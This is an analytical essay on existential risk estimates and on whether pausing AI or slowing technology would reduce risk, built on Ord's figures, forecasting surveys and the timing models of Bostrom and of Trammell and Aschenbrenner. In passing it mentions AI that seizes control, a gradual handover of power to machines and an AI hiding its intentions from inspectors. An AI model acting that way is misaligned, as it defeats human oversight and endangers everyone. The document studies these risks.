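| **All natural risk, apart from pandemics** | **1 in 10,000** |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Other human-made dangers | Between 1 in 30 and 1 in 20 |
| **Total** | **1 in 6** |

The total risk is more than 1,600 times the natural risk. Natural pandemics have a separate row because modern travel and medicine have changed them so much that the survival record is a less reliable guide.

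Ord's total for natural risk comes from the survival record and is close to the limit of 1 in 870,000 per year, or 1 in 8,700 per century. He estimated the risk from unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human ones, by multiplying two probabilities based on his own judgement. He thinks there is about a 50% chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that humanity would then lose control of its future.

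He estimates that the risk from engineered pandemics is more than 300 times the risk from natural ones, because someone might design a pathogen to kill as many people as possible. Natural selection favours pathogens that spread, and killing the host often doesn't help them do so. He is less worried about accidents in gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them, because the resulting pathogens are usually not very different from those in nature. He worries mostly about weapons programmes and groups that want to kill everyone.

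Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 is based on the assumption that humanity will respond to these dangers as they become more obvious. If people mostly kept ignoring them, he would put the risk at about 1 in 3. The table is therefore a forecast of human behaviour as well as of technology, unlike an estimate for asteroid impacts.

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, Ord said he thought the risk from climate change had fallen. Emissions were no longer on course for the worst scenario, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had narrowed its likely range for warming if carbon dioxide doubles, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. The narrower range also excludes some of the mildest outcomes, but most of the existential risk comes from extreme warming.

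He thought the risk from nuclear war had risen. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers closer to conflict, and the last major treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in February 2026. He had originally put the risk at 1 in 1,000, partly because scientists knew of no way a war with existing arsenals would cause extinction. Much larger arsenals would weaken that argument.

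Ord saw large changes, for better and for worse, in the risks from pandemics and AI. Scientists had developed several COVID-19 vaccines within a year, a process that had typically taken decades, but governments had spent little on preparing for the next pandemic. AI systems had learned a great deal about human values from their training text, and governments had begun to take the danger seriously, but the largest technology companies were racing each other. He was somewhat reassured that language models were not inherently agents that pursue goals, but he expected people to build agents out of them. He gave no new estimates because he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and none had changed that much.

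### What other forecasters think

Ord is one person, so it helps to compare his estimates with those of a larger group. Between June and October 2022, 169 people forecast global risks in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 89 were experts and 80 were "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting short-term events. They worked through four stages, with incentives to give reasons that would improve other people's forecasts as well as their own.

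The two groups still disagreed at the end. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 1%. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, the medians were 20% and 9%. Neither question matches Ord's, because his estimate also includes permanent collapse and dystopia. An expert who gave extinction a 6% chance could accept a total close to his 1 in 6 only if they thought these other outcomes were together more likely than extinction.

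A newer survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), shows how much such forecasts depend on the speed of AI progress. In May and June 2026, the institute asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of people within a five-year period. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert gives a 2% chance of such a catastrophe from AI by 2100. If AI can by then match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work, the median estimate is 10% for a catastrophe from AI and 15% for one from any cause.

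The experts also differ over how much of the danger is due to AI. The median expert attributes about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk to AI in the fast scenario and about 30% in the slow one. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, some forecasters thought AI would become so involved in everything that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine, while others thought the remaining dangers were still substantial. These percentages are not estimates of existential risk, because most disasters that killed a tenth of humanity would probably not be existential, though they would be far worse than any war in history.

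Older surveys give results closer to Ord's. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite one from 2008 in which specialists in global catastrophes put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 19%. They also cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something equally bad.

### How much weight can the estimates bear?

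None of these figures for human-made risk is a measured frequency. They record what people believe after considering the evidence.

Critics argue that numbers make these beliefs look more reliable than they are. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins consider it reasonable to see some guesswork in Ord's figures, and note that Thorstad finds Ord's estimates for climate change and engineered pandemics too high. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* praises the book as a whole but warns that readers could become too attached to the numbers despite Ord's many caveats. The people who answer such surveys may also be unrepresentative, since those who worry about extinction are more likely to make a career of studying it. That objection applies less to superforecasters, but their success at predicting events a year or two ahead may not carry over to events many decades away.

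Ord replies that avoiding numbers would leave readers worse off. If he called a risk "serious", some people would take him to mean one in a million, which is enough to justify wearing a seat belt, and others would assume something far higher. He intends his figures to show the right order of magnitude, and says that the evidence in his book doesn't compel anyone to accept them. Preventing such misunderstandings is a good reason to publish estimates, but it doesn't make them more accurate.

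Human-made risk could still exceed natural risk, however, even if the estimates are far off. Ord's total would have to be more than 1,600 times too high for human-made risk to be as low as his estimate of natural risk. Even the superforecasters' 1% chance of extinction by 2100 is about 110 times the natural risk over the same period if that risk is 1 in 870,000 per year, and 11 times if it is 1 in 87,000. Natural risk could be of similar size only at the most cautious limit, 1 in 14,000 per year, which is many times higher than the extinction rates of other mammals suggest.

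Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compare natural and human-made risk using the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious limit for natural risk. But the one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption, and someone who thinks human-made extinction is practically impossible could replace it with zero and reject the comparison. The survival record can show that natural risk is low, but the case that human-made risk is high has to rest on arguments about particular technologies.

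### When does natural risk catch up?

Natural risk is small in any one century, but it adds up for as long as people have no defence against it. At a constant rate of 1 in 870,000 per year, the chance of avoiding natural extinction for T years is exp(−T/870,000). This falls to 5 in 6 when T = 870,000 × ln(6/5), or about 160,000 years. One century at Ord's estimated risk of 1 in 6 is therefore about as dangerous as 1,600 centuries of natural risk at that rate.

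| Risk from human-made dangers this century | Years for natural risk to match it at 1 in 870,000 per year | Years at 1 in 87,000 per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8,700 | 870 |
| 6% | 54,000 | 5,400 |
| 1 in 6 | 160,000 | 16,000 |

In every row, human-made dangers are the main threat for at least the next several centuries. Whether they remain so depends on whether human-made risk falls. If it stayed at 1 in 6 per century, it would always exceed natural risk. If it halved each century, as in an earlier example, all future human-made risk would add up to about as much as 310,000 years of natural risk. Most of it would come in the first few centuries, and nearly all the danger after that would be natural.

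A constant yearly risk of 1 in 870,000 would leave humanity a 32% chance of surviving one million years and about a 1 in 100,000 chance of surviving ten million. A human-made risk that settled at the same rate would have the same effect. A risk too small to notice in a single century could therefore matter more in the long run than all the risk humanity faces this century.

The true natural rate may be much lower than this. The fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years. If these were the only natural events that could end humanity, and any one of them would, the chance of surviving ten million years would be about 72%. The chance of surviving a billion years would still be practically zero, even without the brightening Sun. To last that long, people would need defences against flood basalts and the largest asteroids that kept working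 through dozens of events of a kind humans have never faced.

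## Would pausing one technology remove the risk?

A pause halts the development of one technology, either for a limited time or until stated conditions are met. A pause on advanced AI would address the largest single risk in Ord's estimates. Even if it worked perfectly, the risk from everything else would be far too high for lasting safety.

### What would remain without AI

Ord puts this century's risk from unaligned AI at 1 in 10 and the total risk at 1 in 6. Subtracting the first from the second leaves 6.7%. If the risks are independent, we should divide the chances of survival instead: (1 − 1/6) ÷ (1 − 1/10) is about 0.926, which leaves a risk of 7.4%.

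Adding up Ord's other items gives a slightly higher figure, about 9%, because he rounded his estimates. The sum includes engineered pandemics, nuclear war, climate change, the natural hazards and three items listed in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*: unforeseen human-made dangers (1 in 30), a group that includes nanotechnology and dystopias (1 in 50), and environmental damage other than climate change (1 in 1,000).

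The table assumes independent risks and shows what would happen if the remaining risk recurred in every century, which Ord doesn't claim.

| Risk removed | Remaining risk per century | Survive 10 centuries | Survive 100 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 16% | About 1 in 80 million |
| Engineered pandemics | 13.8% | 23% | About 1 in 3 million |
| AI | 7.4% | 46% | About 1 in 2,200 |
| AI and engineered pandemics | 4.2% | 65% | About 1 in 74 |

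Removing the risk from AI would greatly improve humanity's chance of surviving ten centuries, but humanity would still have almost no chance of surviving a hundred. No pause could target the 1 in 30 risk that Ord assigns to unforeseen dangers, because nobody knows which technology to stop. Even if that were the only risk, facing it every century would leave humanity about a 3% chance of surviving a hundred centuries.

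A pause might also fail to remove all of the 1 in 10. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* points out that Ord doesn't define "unaligned AI" precisely. He mostly discusses a system that seizes control, but he also mentions a gradual handover of power to machines and deliberate misuse. Halting new systems would prevent a takeover by a machine not yet built, but people could still misuse existing ones.

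These calculations also treat AI as separate from the other dangers. If AI makes it easier to design pathogens, pausing it would reduce the risk from engineered pandemics too. If AI would help to prevent pandemics and wars, a pause would leave those risks higher than they would be without one.

### Removing, postponing and lowering a risk

A permanent ban that nobody broke would remove the risk from AI. A temporary pause would only postpone this transition risk, unless people used the time to make the technology safer.

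The value of each depends on how AI would affect the other dangers. Suppose AI carries a one-time 10% risk when people first build it, and all other dangers together carry a 9% risk per century. The table shows humanity's chance of surviving the next two centuries.

| What people do | If AI doesn't change the other risks | If successful AI ends the other risks |
|---|---|---|
| Build AI now | 75% | 90% |
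| Wait a century and learn nothing | 75% | 82% |
| Wait a century and cut AI's risk to 2% | 81% | 89% |
| Wait 20 years and cut AI's risk to 2% | 81% | 96% |
| Never build AI | 83% | 83% |

If AI doesn't change the other risks, waiting doesn't lower humanity's chance of survival, and never building AI is safest. If successful AI would end the other risks, a century is too long to wait, even for a large improvement in safety, because humanity would avoid eight percentage points of risk from AI but face nine from everything else in the meantime. A shorter pause that brought the same improvement would be much better than building AI now or never building it.

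### How long is it worth waiting?

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) reviews several models of whether to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The simplest compares the one-time risk of deploying it with the background risk that builds up during the wait.

Let λ be the background risk per year, and p(t) the probability that the technology works safely if people deploy it after t years. The model assumes that failure is an existential catastrophe and success ends all other existential risk. Humanity's chance of reaching safety is then

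W(t) = e^(−λt) × p(t)

The first factor is the chance of lasting until deployment, and the second is the chance that deployment goes well. The rate of change is

W′(t) = e^(−λt) × (p′(t) − λp(t))

This is positive when p′(t)/p(t) is greater than λ. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as the chance of success grows by a larger percentage each year than the percentage of futures lost to other dangers that year.

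For example, suppose the technology would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe today, and safety research reduces that chance at a rate of 5% per year. Then p(t) = 1 − 0.2e^(−0.05t), and the best time to deploy is

t = 20 × ln((0.01 + 0.2λ)/λ)

| Background risk per year | Best wait | Risk from the technology at deployment | Total chance of reaching safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 years | 17% | 80.3% |
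| 0.1% | 46 years | 2% | 93.6% |
| 1 in 870,000 | About 180 years | 0.002% | 99.98% |

Immediate deployment would give an 80% chance in every row. Waiting for the best length of time adds almost 14 percentage points to that chance when the background risk is 0.1% per year, but very little when it is 1%. Above 1.25%, it is best not to wait.

On Ord's figures, a risk of 7 to 9% per century would remain without AI. That is slightly less than 0.1% per year, so the best wait in this example would be about 50 years. The last row uses the upper limit on natural risk from the survival record, and would apply only if the paused technology were the only remaining human-made danger.

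The condition also helps explain why pessimists about AI favour long delays. Suppose research adds a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of success each year, while the background risk is 0.1%. If the chance starts at 2%, the first year of research raises it by 5% of its value, which far outweighs the background risk. If it starts at 90%, the same research raises it by only about 0.11% of its value, barely more than the risk, so waiting is hardly worthwhile.

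### What the answer depends on

Slower safety progress lengthens the best wait, until progress becomes too slow to justify any delay. With a background risk of 0.1% per year and the same 20% starting risk, the best wait is about 18 years if the technology's risk falls at 20% per year, and 79 years if it falls at 1%. If it falls at only 0.1%, deploying at once is best.

Research must also keep making progress throughout the pause. If it stalled after ten years, perhaps because researchers couldn't learn more without building the next system, the chance of reaching safety would peak at 87%. Continuing the pause for the full 46 years would lower that chance to 84%.

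A pause that breaks down can be worse than no pause. Suppose a careless developer breaks the pause after ten years and deploys a system with a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe. Humanity's chance of reaching safety would then be about 69%, compared with 80% for immediate deployment and 94% if the pause had lasted 46 years. On these numbers, the pause is worth attempting only if the chance of such a breakdown is below about 56%.

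Competitors may have reasons to break a pause even if humanity would gain by waiting. A government that estimates its chance of destruction in war at 1% a year might deploy when the technology's risk was still 17%. Humanity, with a background risk of 0.1%, would do better to wait until that risk was 2%. Tan notes in *The Suicide Region* that standard investment theory predicts delay when uncertainty is extreme, yet the United States and China are speeding up investment in AI while acknowledging that it could cause a global catastrophe. Tan models their race as a preemption game, in which a player who waits may let a rival move first.

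The model's most ambitious assumption is that success ends every other risk. If success only lowers the background risk from λ to a smaller rate μ, waiting is worthwhile as long as p′/p is greater than λ − μ. If AI halved a background risk of 0.1% per year, the best wait in the main example would rise from 46 years to about 60. If AI had no effect on the other dangers, waiting would be worthwhile as long as AI's own safety was improving, however slowly. If AI made the other dangers worse, never building it could be best.

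In the basic model, never building the technology is always the worst choice in the long run, because a constant background risk makes an existential catastrophe inevitable. Even a 1% chance of success would be better than none. This argument for deploying dangerous technology fails if humanity has another way to make its total risk finite.

Real AI development also involves many releases, each of which may carry some risk. A participant in the EA Forum discussion *What is the risk level below which you'd be OK with unpausing* suggests that AI's help with climate change and nuclear war might justify accepting a little more risk. But that help might take several more generations of models, and their risks would add up. If each release carried a 1 in 10,000 risk, a hundred releases would carry a total risk of about 1%.

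### How much delay is safety worth?

Bostrom's much-cited *Astronomical Waste* (2003) argues for putting safety before speed. In his view, an advanced civilisation could support an enormous number of happy lives across the reachable universe, and every year of delay means that some of those lives never happen. He nevertheless concludes that standard utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, should maximise the probability that humanity eventually settles space and worry much less about when. On his figures, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

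If the future lasted a billion years, losing the first 10 million would be a 1% loss, about the same as raising the risk of losing everything by one percentage point.

Delaying a technology by 10 million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point is worthwhile only if total risk still falls by one point after counting the risk humanity faces during the delay. Even at a natural risk of 1 in 870,000 per year, humanity would almost certainly not last 10 million years. In the timing model, raising AI's chance of success from 90% to 91% would justify a delay of about 9,600 years at that natural rate, and only 11 years at a background risk of 0.1% per year. Safety is still worth some delay, but much less than 10 million years.

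In his 2023 essay *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett, who favours faster AI development, questions the moral assumptions behind Bostrom's conclusion. He argues that it holds only if value increases in proportion to the resources a civilisation uses, existing people can be replaced without serious moral loss, and the distant future counts as much as the present. It also depends on humanity's descendants building an equally valuable civilisation after the delay. Barnett finds this last assumption hard to reconcile with the fear that AI will have the wrong values, because if human values are that fragile, a million years of cultural and biological change could also erase them.

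### Pausing until AI is safe

Some people want a halt with no end date. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, call for a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure to support it and research into better algorithms. They think building superintelligence now would almost certainly kill everyone. Bostrom notes that they still seem to want people to build it eventually, after a very long delay. The essay *What if we just didn't build AGI* questions the common assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the mental work people do, is inevitable. It argues that not building AGI is an obvious, though not easy, way to avoid its existential risks.

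In *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, the campaign group PauseAI calls for an international treaty that would pause development of the largest general models until there was broad technical and democratic agreement that people knew how to do it safely. The treaty would allow some approved training runs and wouldn't affect most specialised AI, such as software for medical diagnosis.

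PauseAI accepts that a pause could last too long. AI development might become taboo, and humanity might then face another existential danger that AI could have helped it avoid. The group proposes stating in advance the conditions for resuming development. It thinks pausing too late is more likely than pausing too long.

The conditions for resuming development could still cause too long a delay. PauseAI says that development should resume when it becomes possible to build "provably safe" AI. In the main example, with a background risk of 0.1% per year, the technology's risk would take 106 years to fall to 0.1%. Waiting that long for near-certainty would give humanity about a 90% chance of reaching safety, compared with 94% if it deployed at 46 years and about 80% if it deployed immediately.

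Lifting a pause could also be dangerous. PauseAI quotes an estimate that computer chips could make AI systems at least 16 times faster after ten years and 256 times faster after twenty. If developers could suddenly use all of this extra power (a hardware "overhang"), AI could advance very quickly, with little time for safety testing. PauseAI therefore also supports restricting relevant hardware and algorithms, although it acknowledges that algorithms are harder to control.

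### Could a pause hold, and could it end?

Some past moratoriums were lifted, while others were extended or left open-ended. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett cites the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research and the 2014 moratorium on gain-of-function research as pauses that were later lifted. By contrast, a 1958 moratorium on testing nuclear weapons above ground became part of a treaty in 1963, and many countries' moratoriums on human cloning have no clear end. Germany's three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, announced after the Fukushima accident in 2011, became part of a plan to close all of the country's nuclear plants.

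In 2023, Barnett gave a 10 to 50% chance that legal restrictions would delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end date. He doubted that companies could prove their systems safe within decades, because an AI might hide its intentions even from careful inspectors. A government that required proof might therefore keep extending a temporary pause.

Barnett also argued that a long pause would become harder to enforce. The price of computing has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. Even if an international ban raised chip prices tenfold, continuing progress could bring them back to their original level in about a decade. Better algorithms would make training cheaper still. He concluded that a ban lasting more than a few decades would probably require a global police state. Such a regime might come to see technological stagnation as natural, which would give other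 existential catastrophes time to occur.

Several people who replied to the essay support strong restrictions on AI but don't accept that the only options are a police state or no pause. One argues that countries would abandon a pause before they accepted totalitarian rule, so calling for a pause adds little to the danger. Another wants indefinite controls on dangerous systems but would allow any system that researchers can show is safe. He compares this to banning nuclear tests while allowing laboratory research, and says governments need to build a "stop button" before they know whether they will need to use it.

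These replies weaken the case that every pause leads to a police state, but they don't show that a pause could last long enough to remove the risk permanently. If countries would abandon a pause when enforcement became too intrusive, the pause could allow time for safety work but couldn't be a permanent solution.

Bostrom thinks a pause is least likely to backfire if the leading developer uses its lead over competitors to take extra care. Such a pause needs no enforcement agency, but it ends when a rival catches up, which could take only a few months. A government moratorium could last longer, but might exempt military projects and move AI development into secret programmes. An international prohibition could prevent this if inspectors could verify it, but it would carry the greatest risk of becoming permanent. He suggests that the United States and China might instead agree to suspend large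 training runs for a limited time, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle.

### Barnett's case against delay

Barnett (2026) adds in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* that AI might not threaten the future the way an asteroid does. An asteroid could end intelligent life on Earth, while an AI that killed everyone might build its own civilisation and settle the galaxy. Barnett agrees that this would be terrible for the people alive now, but he thinks much of the long-term value could survive.

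On Greaves's view of successors, this need not be an existential catastrophe if the AIs had lives as rich as ours. But some of Barnett's critics doubt that AI would be conscious. Barnett replies that there is no good reason to think consciousness requires biology. Someone unsure whether AI would be conscious would still have a strong reason to avoid the risk.

Barnett would accept a one-year delay to reduce the chance of human extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay to reduce it by one point. He says nearly a billion people would die of disease and ageing in a decade, and faster medical progress might have saved many of them. This number is probably too high, since Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day from all causes comes to about 620 million in ten years, but the loss would still be enormous. In the timing model, a ten-year delay for a one-point reduction roughly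 breaks even if the background risk is 0.1% per year, so the deaths of people alive today would be enough to decide against it.

Barnett also doubts that delay would make AI much safer. He argues that aircraft, lifts and anaesthetics became safer because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and improved the next version. He sees the same process in language models, which have become better at following users' intentions and safety rules. In a separate comment, Barnett puts the chance that all intelligent life on Earth will die out this century at around 1%.

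Learning from failures works only if people survive them. Engineers can study a plane crash and change the design, but nobody could do this after an existential catastrophe. Small failures of weaker AI systems might still provide useful warnings, which supports Barnett's view that researchers need experience with real systems. But it doesn't follow that development should go faster. A commenter on his essay points out that people find it harder to adapt when a technology changes very quickly.

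### Counting the deaths of people alive now

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist. For them, the main danger of waiting is death from ordinary causes, a different background risk from the one in *Astronomical Waste*. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

Bostrom assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live, and that superintelligence could raise this to 1,400 by keeping everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. In a simple choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, a launch with a probability x of killing everyone increases life expectancy if

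(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

The launch therefore increases expected lifespan as long as the risk is below about 97%. This threshold applies only if there are just two choices. If people can also wait for a safer system, the acceptable risk is usually much lower.

In his basic timing model, people face a yearly death rate of m₀ = 1/40 before superintelligence and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful launch. If the launch risk starts at p₀ and falls at a rate r, expected remaining life is greatest when

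t = (1/r) × ln(p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁))

If the result is negative, launching immediately is best. In the earlier example, with a 20% starting risk and a 5% rate of safety progress, the best wait was 46 years when the only background danger was an existential risk of 0.1% per year. The danger of waiting is now 2.5% per year, 25 times higher, so launching immediately is best. If the starting risk is 50%, the best wait is about nine years, and if it is 80%, about 18 years.

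Bostrom then adds several complications. People may care less about years in the distant future, or may not value a lifespan 35 times longer 35 times as much, and both usually favour more caution. A better quality of life after superintelligence favours an earlier launch. So does giving extra weight to people who are old, ill or poor, since they have less to lose and may not live long enough to benefit from a later one. If medicine greatly slowed ageing without superintelligence, fewer people would die during the wait, and longer delays could be best.

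The timing of the pause matters too. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI first becomes possible, when researchers can study the actual system and use it in their work. The easiest improvements might come within weeks or months, with slower gains over the next year or so. In many of his scenarios, it is therefore best to reach AGI quickly and then wait a few months or years before deploying it widely.

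In another version, researchers don't initially know how dangerous the system is. They start by treating seven possible levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, as equally likely, and test the system repeatedly as they make it safer. The best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. These tests can usually identify a very dangerous system, but not distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

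All these results leave out future generations. Bostrom also sets aside "arcane" considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds and the possibility that we live in a simulation. He says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself, and that existential risk would become a central concern if future people counted. *Optimal Timing* and *Astronomical Waste* therefore reach different conclusions largely because they count different people.

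In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström argues that Bostrom can't avoid responsibility by leaving the interests of future people for later work. He objects to publishing the case for speed first, especially when policymakers might act on the results. He also doubts that the calculations reflect what people want. Many people care about future generations, and he thinks most would be appalled by an offer of a thousand-year life in return for even a small risk of killing everyone.

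Häggström is especially critical of cases in which Bostrom's models favour an immediate launch despite a 95% risk of disaster. In the basic timing model, this happens only if safety research reduces the risk by less than about 0.06% of its current value each year, so that waiting achieves almost nothing. Whatever the exact number, Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a risk with everyone's lives, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. The timing models can estimate how many years of life people would gain or lose on average, but an average gain doesn't give a company or government the right to take that risk for them.

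## Would halting technological progress altogether be safer?

Stopping all technological progress would prevent new dangers from appearing, but existing ones, such as nuclear arsenals, would remain. A halt could make humanity much safer if almost all existential risk comes from introducing new technologies. But if existing technologies carry a constant risk of their own, a permanent halt would make an eventual catastrophe certain.

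*Existential Risk and Growth*, the economics paper mentioned earlier, examines this choice. In the first version, which he wrote alone in 2020, Aschenbrenner divided research between technologies that raise consumption and technologies that raise safety. He concluded that risk would probably rise and then fall, though catastrophe might be unavoidable if risk grew steeply with the size of the economy. In 2024, Trammell and Aschenbrenner replaced this with simpler models in which technology advances at a given speed and a planner decides how much consumption to give up for safety. They also added the risk of introducing new technologies. The December 2025 version focuses on the speed of progress that minimises total risk, which they argue is "typically positive and may easily be high".

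### If risk depends only on the level of technology

In the simplest model, the hazard rate δ depends only on the level of technology, A. A higher level may be more dangerous, perhaps because more people can engineer pathogens, or safer, because they can also detect new diseases and make vaccines. Technology passes through each level once. If it advances at speed Ȧ, it takes a time of dA/Ȧ to cross a small step dA, so the cumulative risk is

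X = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA

Faster technological progress reduces the time spent at every level of technology, and so reduces the total risk. But a temporary speed-up makes no difference if the total risk is infinite, because catastrophe is then certain either way.

Suppose humanity is entering a stage of technology with a 0.1% annual risk of existential catastrophe. The next stage has a 0.5% annual risk, and after that there is no risk. At the present speed of progress, each of the two risky stages lasts a century.

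| Speed of progress | Survive 100 years | Survive 200 years | Survive 1,000 years | Survive for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present speed | 90% | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Double speed | 74% | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Half speed | 90% | 82% | 30% | 30% |
| Permanent halt in the first stage | 90% | 82% | 37% | 0% |

Doubling the speed of technological progress makes the next century more dangerous but raises the chance of lasting survival from 55% to 74%. People living then would see risk rising and might reasonably blame the faster progress. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that someone concerned mainly with the short term could have good reason to slow it.

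A halt would also look like a success for a long time. In this example, it takes 600 years for a halted society's chance of having survived to fall below that of a society that kept going at the present speed. If the first stage had a hazard rate of only 1 in 870,000 per year, it would take about 435,000 years. A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* similarly argues that stagnation might be better if risk is low now and the peak ahead is very high. That is right for any period that ends before the accumulated risk of standing still exceeds the risk of crossing the peak.

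Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the case against halting progress by imagining a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate might be lower than today's, but people would have to go through the nuclear standoffs and other dangers of the past century again. If such disasters kept happening, one of the repetitions would presumably end in catastrophe.

Permanently faster technological progress can make lasting survival possible where it was impossible before. If the hazard rate is inversely proportional to the level of technology, and technology grows in proportion to time, the hazard rate falls too slowly for its sum over time to be finite. The sum is finite if technology instead grows in proportion to the square of time.

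None of this gives reason to expect that advanced technology will be safe. The model shows only that if further progress would lead to safety, humanity should get there quickly, and if it wouldn't, hurrying can't reduce the chance of surviving for ever, which is already zero. Hurrying could still bring catastrophe sooner. A society that stopped at a primitive and nearly harmless level of technology might last far longer than one that rushed to a level with a permanently high hazard rate.

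### The existential risk Kuznets curve

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's next model, risk might fall because people should be willing to spend more on safety as they become richer. They gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose in a catastrophe. Economists call this a wealth effect and have used it to explain the environmental Kuznets curve, a pattern in which pollution rises as a country industrialises and falls once its people are rich enough to care more about clean air than about further growth.

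In this model, A is the most that society could consume. A planner chooses a share x between 0 and 1, so actual consumption is C = A × x. The rest goes on safety, either through direct spending, such as systems for detecting pandemics, or through bans on risky but profitable activities. The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

where δ̄ is a constant that sets the overall scale of the risk. The exponent α measures how strongly new technology increases risk, and β measures how strongly consuming a smaller share reduces it.

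If α = 1 and β = 2, doubling A without changing x doubles the hazard rate. But if society doubles A and keeps its consumption constant, it halves x. Halving x alone would divide the hazard rate by four, so the two changes together cut it in half. Society could consume up to 41% more than before without increasing the hazard rate.

This is possible only if β is greater than α. Otherwise, people would have to consume less and less as technology advanced to keep the hazard rate from rising. Trammell and Aschenbrenner count an economy that shrinks to nothing as another way of destroying civilisation.

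The planner wants the greatest total well-being over time, but gives less weight to later years. Once safety spending has begun, the best policy balances the benefit of slightly higher consumption against the extra risk:

C^(1−γ) = β × δ × v

Here v is the value of civilisation's future after discounting, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Early on, consumption is low and the future is worth relatively little, so the left side is larger even if society spends nothing on safety, and the planner lets the hazard rate δ rise with technology. Later, v levels off while growth makes further consumption less valuable, so the planner has to reduce δ to keep the two sides equal. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall the "existential risk Kuznets curve".

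Whether humanity can survive for ever depends on γ. If γ is greater than 1, the hazard rate eventually falls exponentially, which is easily fast enough to make survival possible. If γ is exactly 1, it falls in proportion to 1/t, which is just too slow, as an earlier section explained. If γ is less than 1, it settles at a constant above zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite macroeconomic estimates that put γ above 1, and use 1.5 in their simulation.

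The simulation starts in 1949 and takes 2024 as the present. Its other numbers are chosen so that the hazard rate is about 0.1% per year in 2024 and peaks around 2049. The mid-century peak is an illustrative assumption, not a forecast. Under these assumptions, humanity has about a 65% chance of lasting survival from 2024 onwards.

More than 90% of the remaining risk comes after the peak, because the decline is slow. In the long run, the hazard rate falls by only 0.4% per year, so it takes about 173 years to halve, during which technology becomes 32 times more productive. (In another version, where safety comes from adding independent backups, the same growth and the same value of γ give a decline of 1% per year.) If growth slowed so much that technology increased only as the fifth power of time, the hazard rate would fall too slowly and catastrophe would be certain. Catastrophe would also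 be certain if growth stopped permanently, however rich society had become. This version of safety needs growth that never stops, and physical limits may not allow that.

Faster growth helps in this model because it shortens the time spent at each level of technology and because people who expect a richer future have more reason to protect it now. But a single burst of progress helps only a little. Jumping ten years ahead in 2024 would raise the chance of survival by only about 0.7 percentage points, the same gain as reducing the hazard rate by about 2.6% at every date.

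### If the danger comes from change itself

So far, all risk has been state risk, so it isn't surprising that leaving dangerous states quickly makes people safer. Introducing new technologies may be the greater danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner represent this transition risk by adding the speed of progress to the hazard rate:

δ = δ̄ × A^α × Ȧ^ζ × x^β

The exponent ζ determines whether doing several dangerous experiments at once is worse than doing them one after another. If technology advances twice as fast, it spends half as long at each level, so if policy stays the same, the risk of a given advance is multiplied by 2^(ζ−1).

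- If ζ = 1, speed makes no difference. Ten experiments that each carry a 1% risk are equally dangerous in one year or over a century.
- If ζ = 2, doubling the speed doubles the cumulative risk of the same advance. This might happen if researchers had no time to learn from one experiment before starting the next.
- If ζ = 0.5, doubling the speed reduces it by about 29%.

If all risk is transition risk, a complete halt is always the safest choice, because a society that runs no experiments faces no danger from them.

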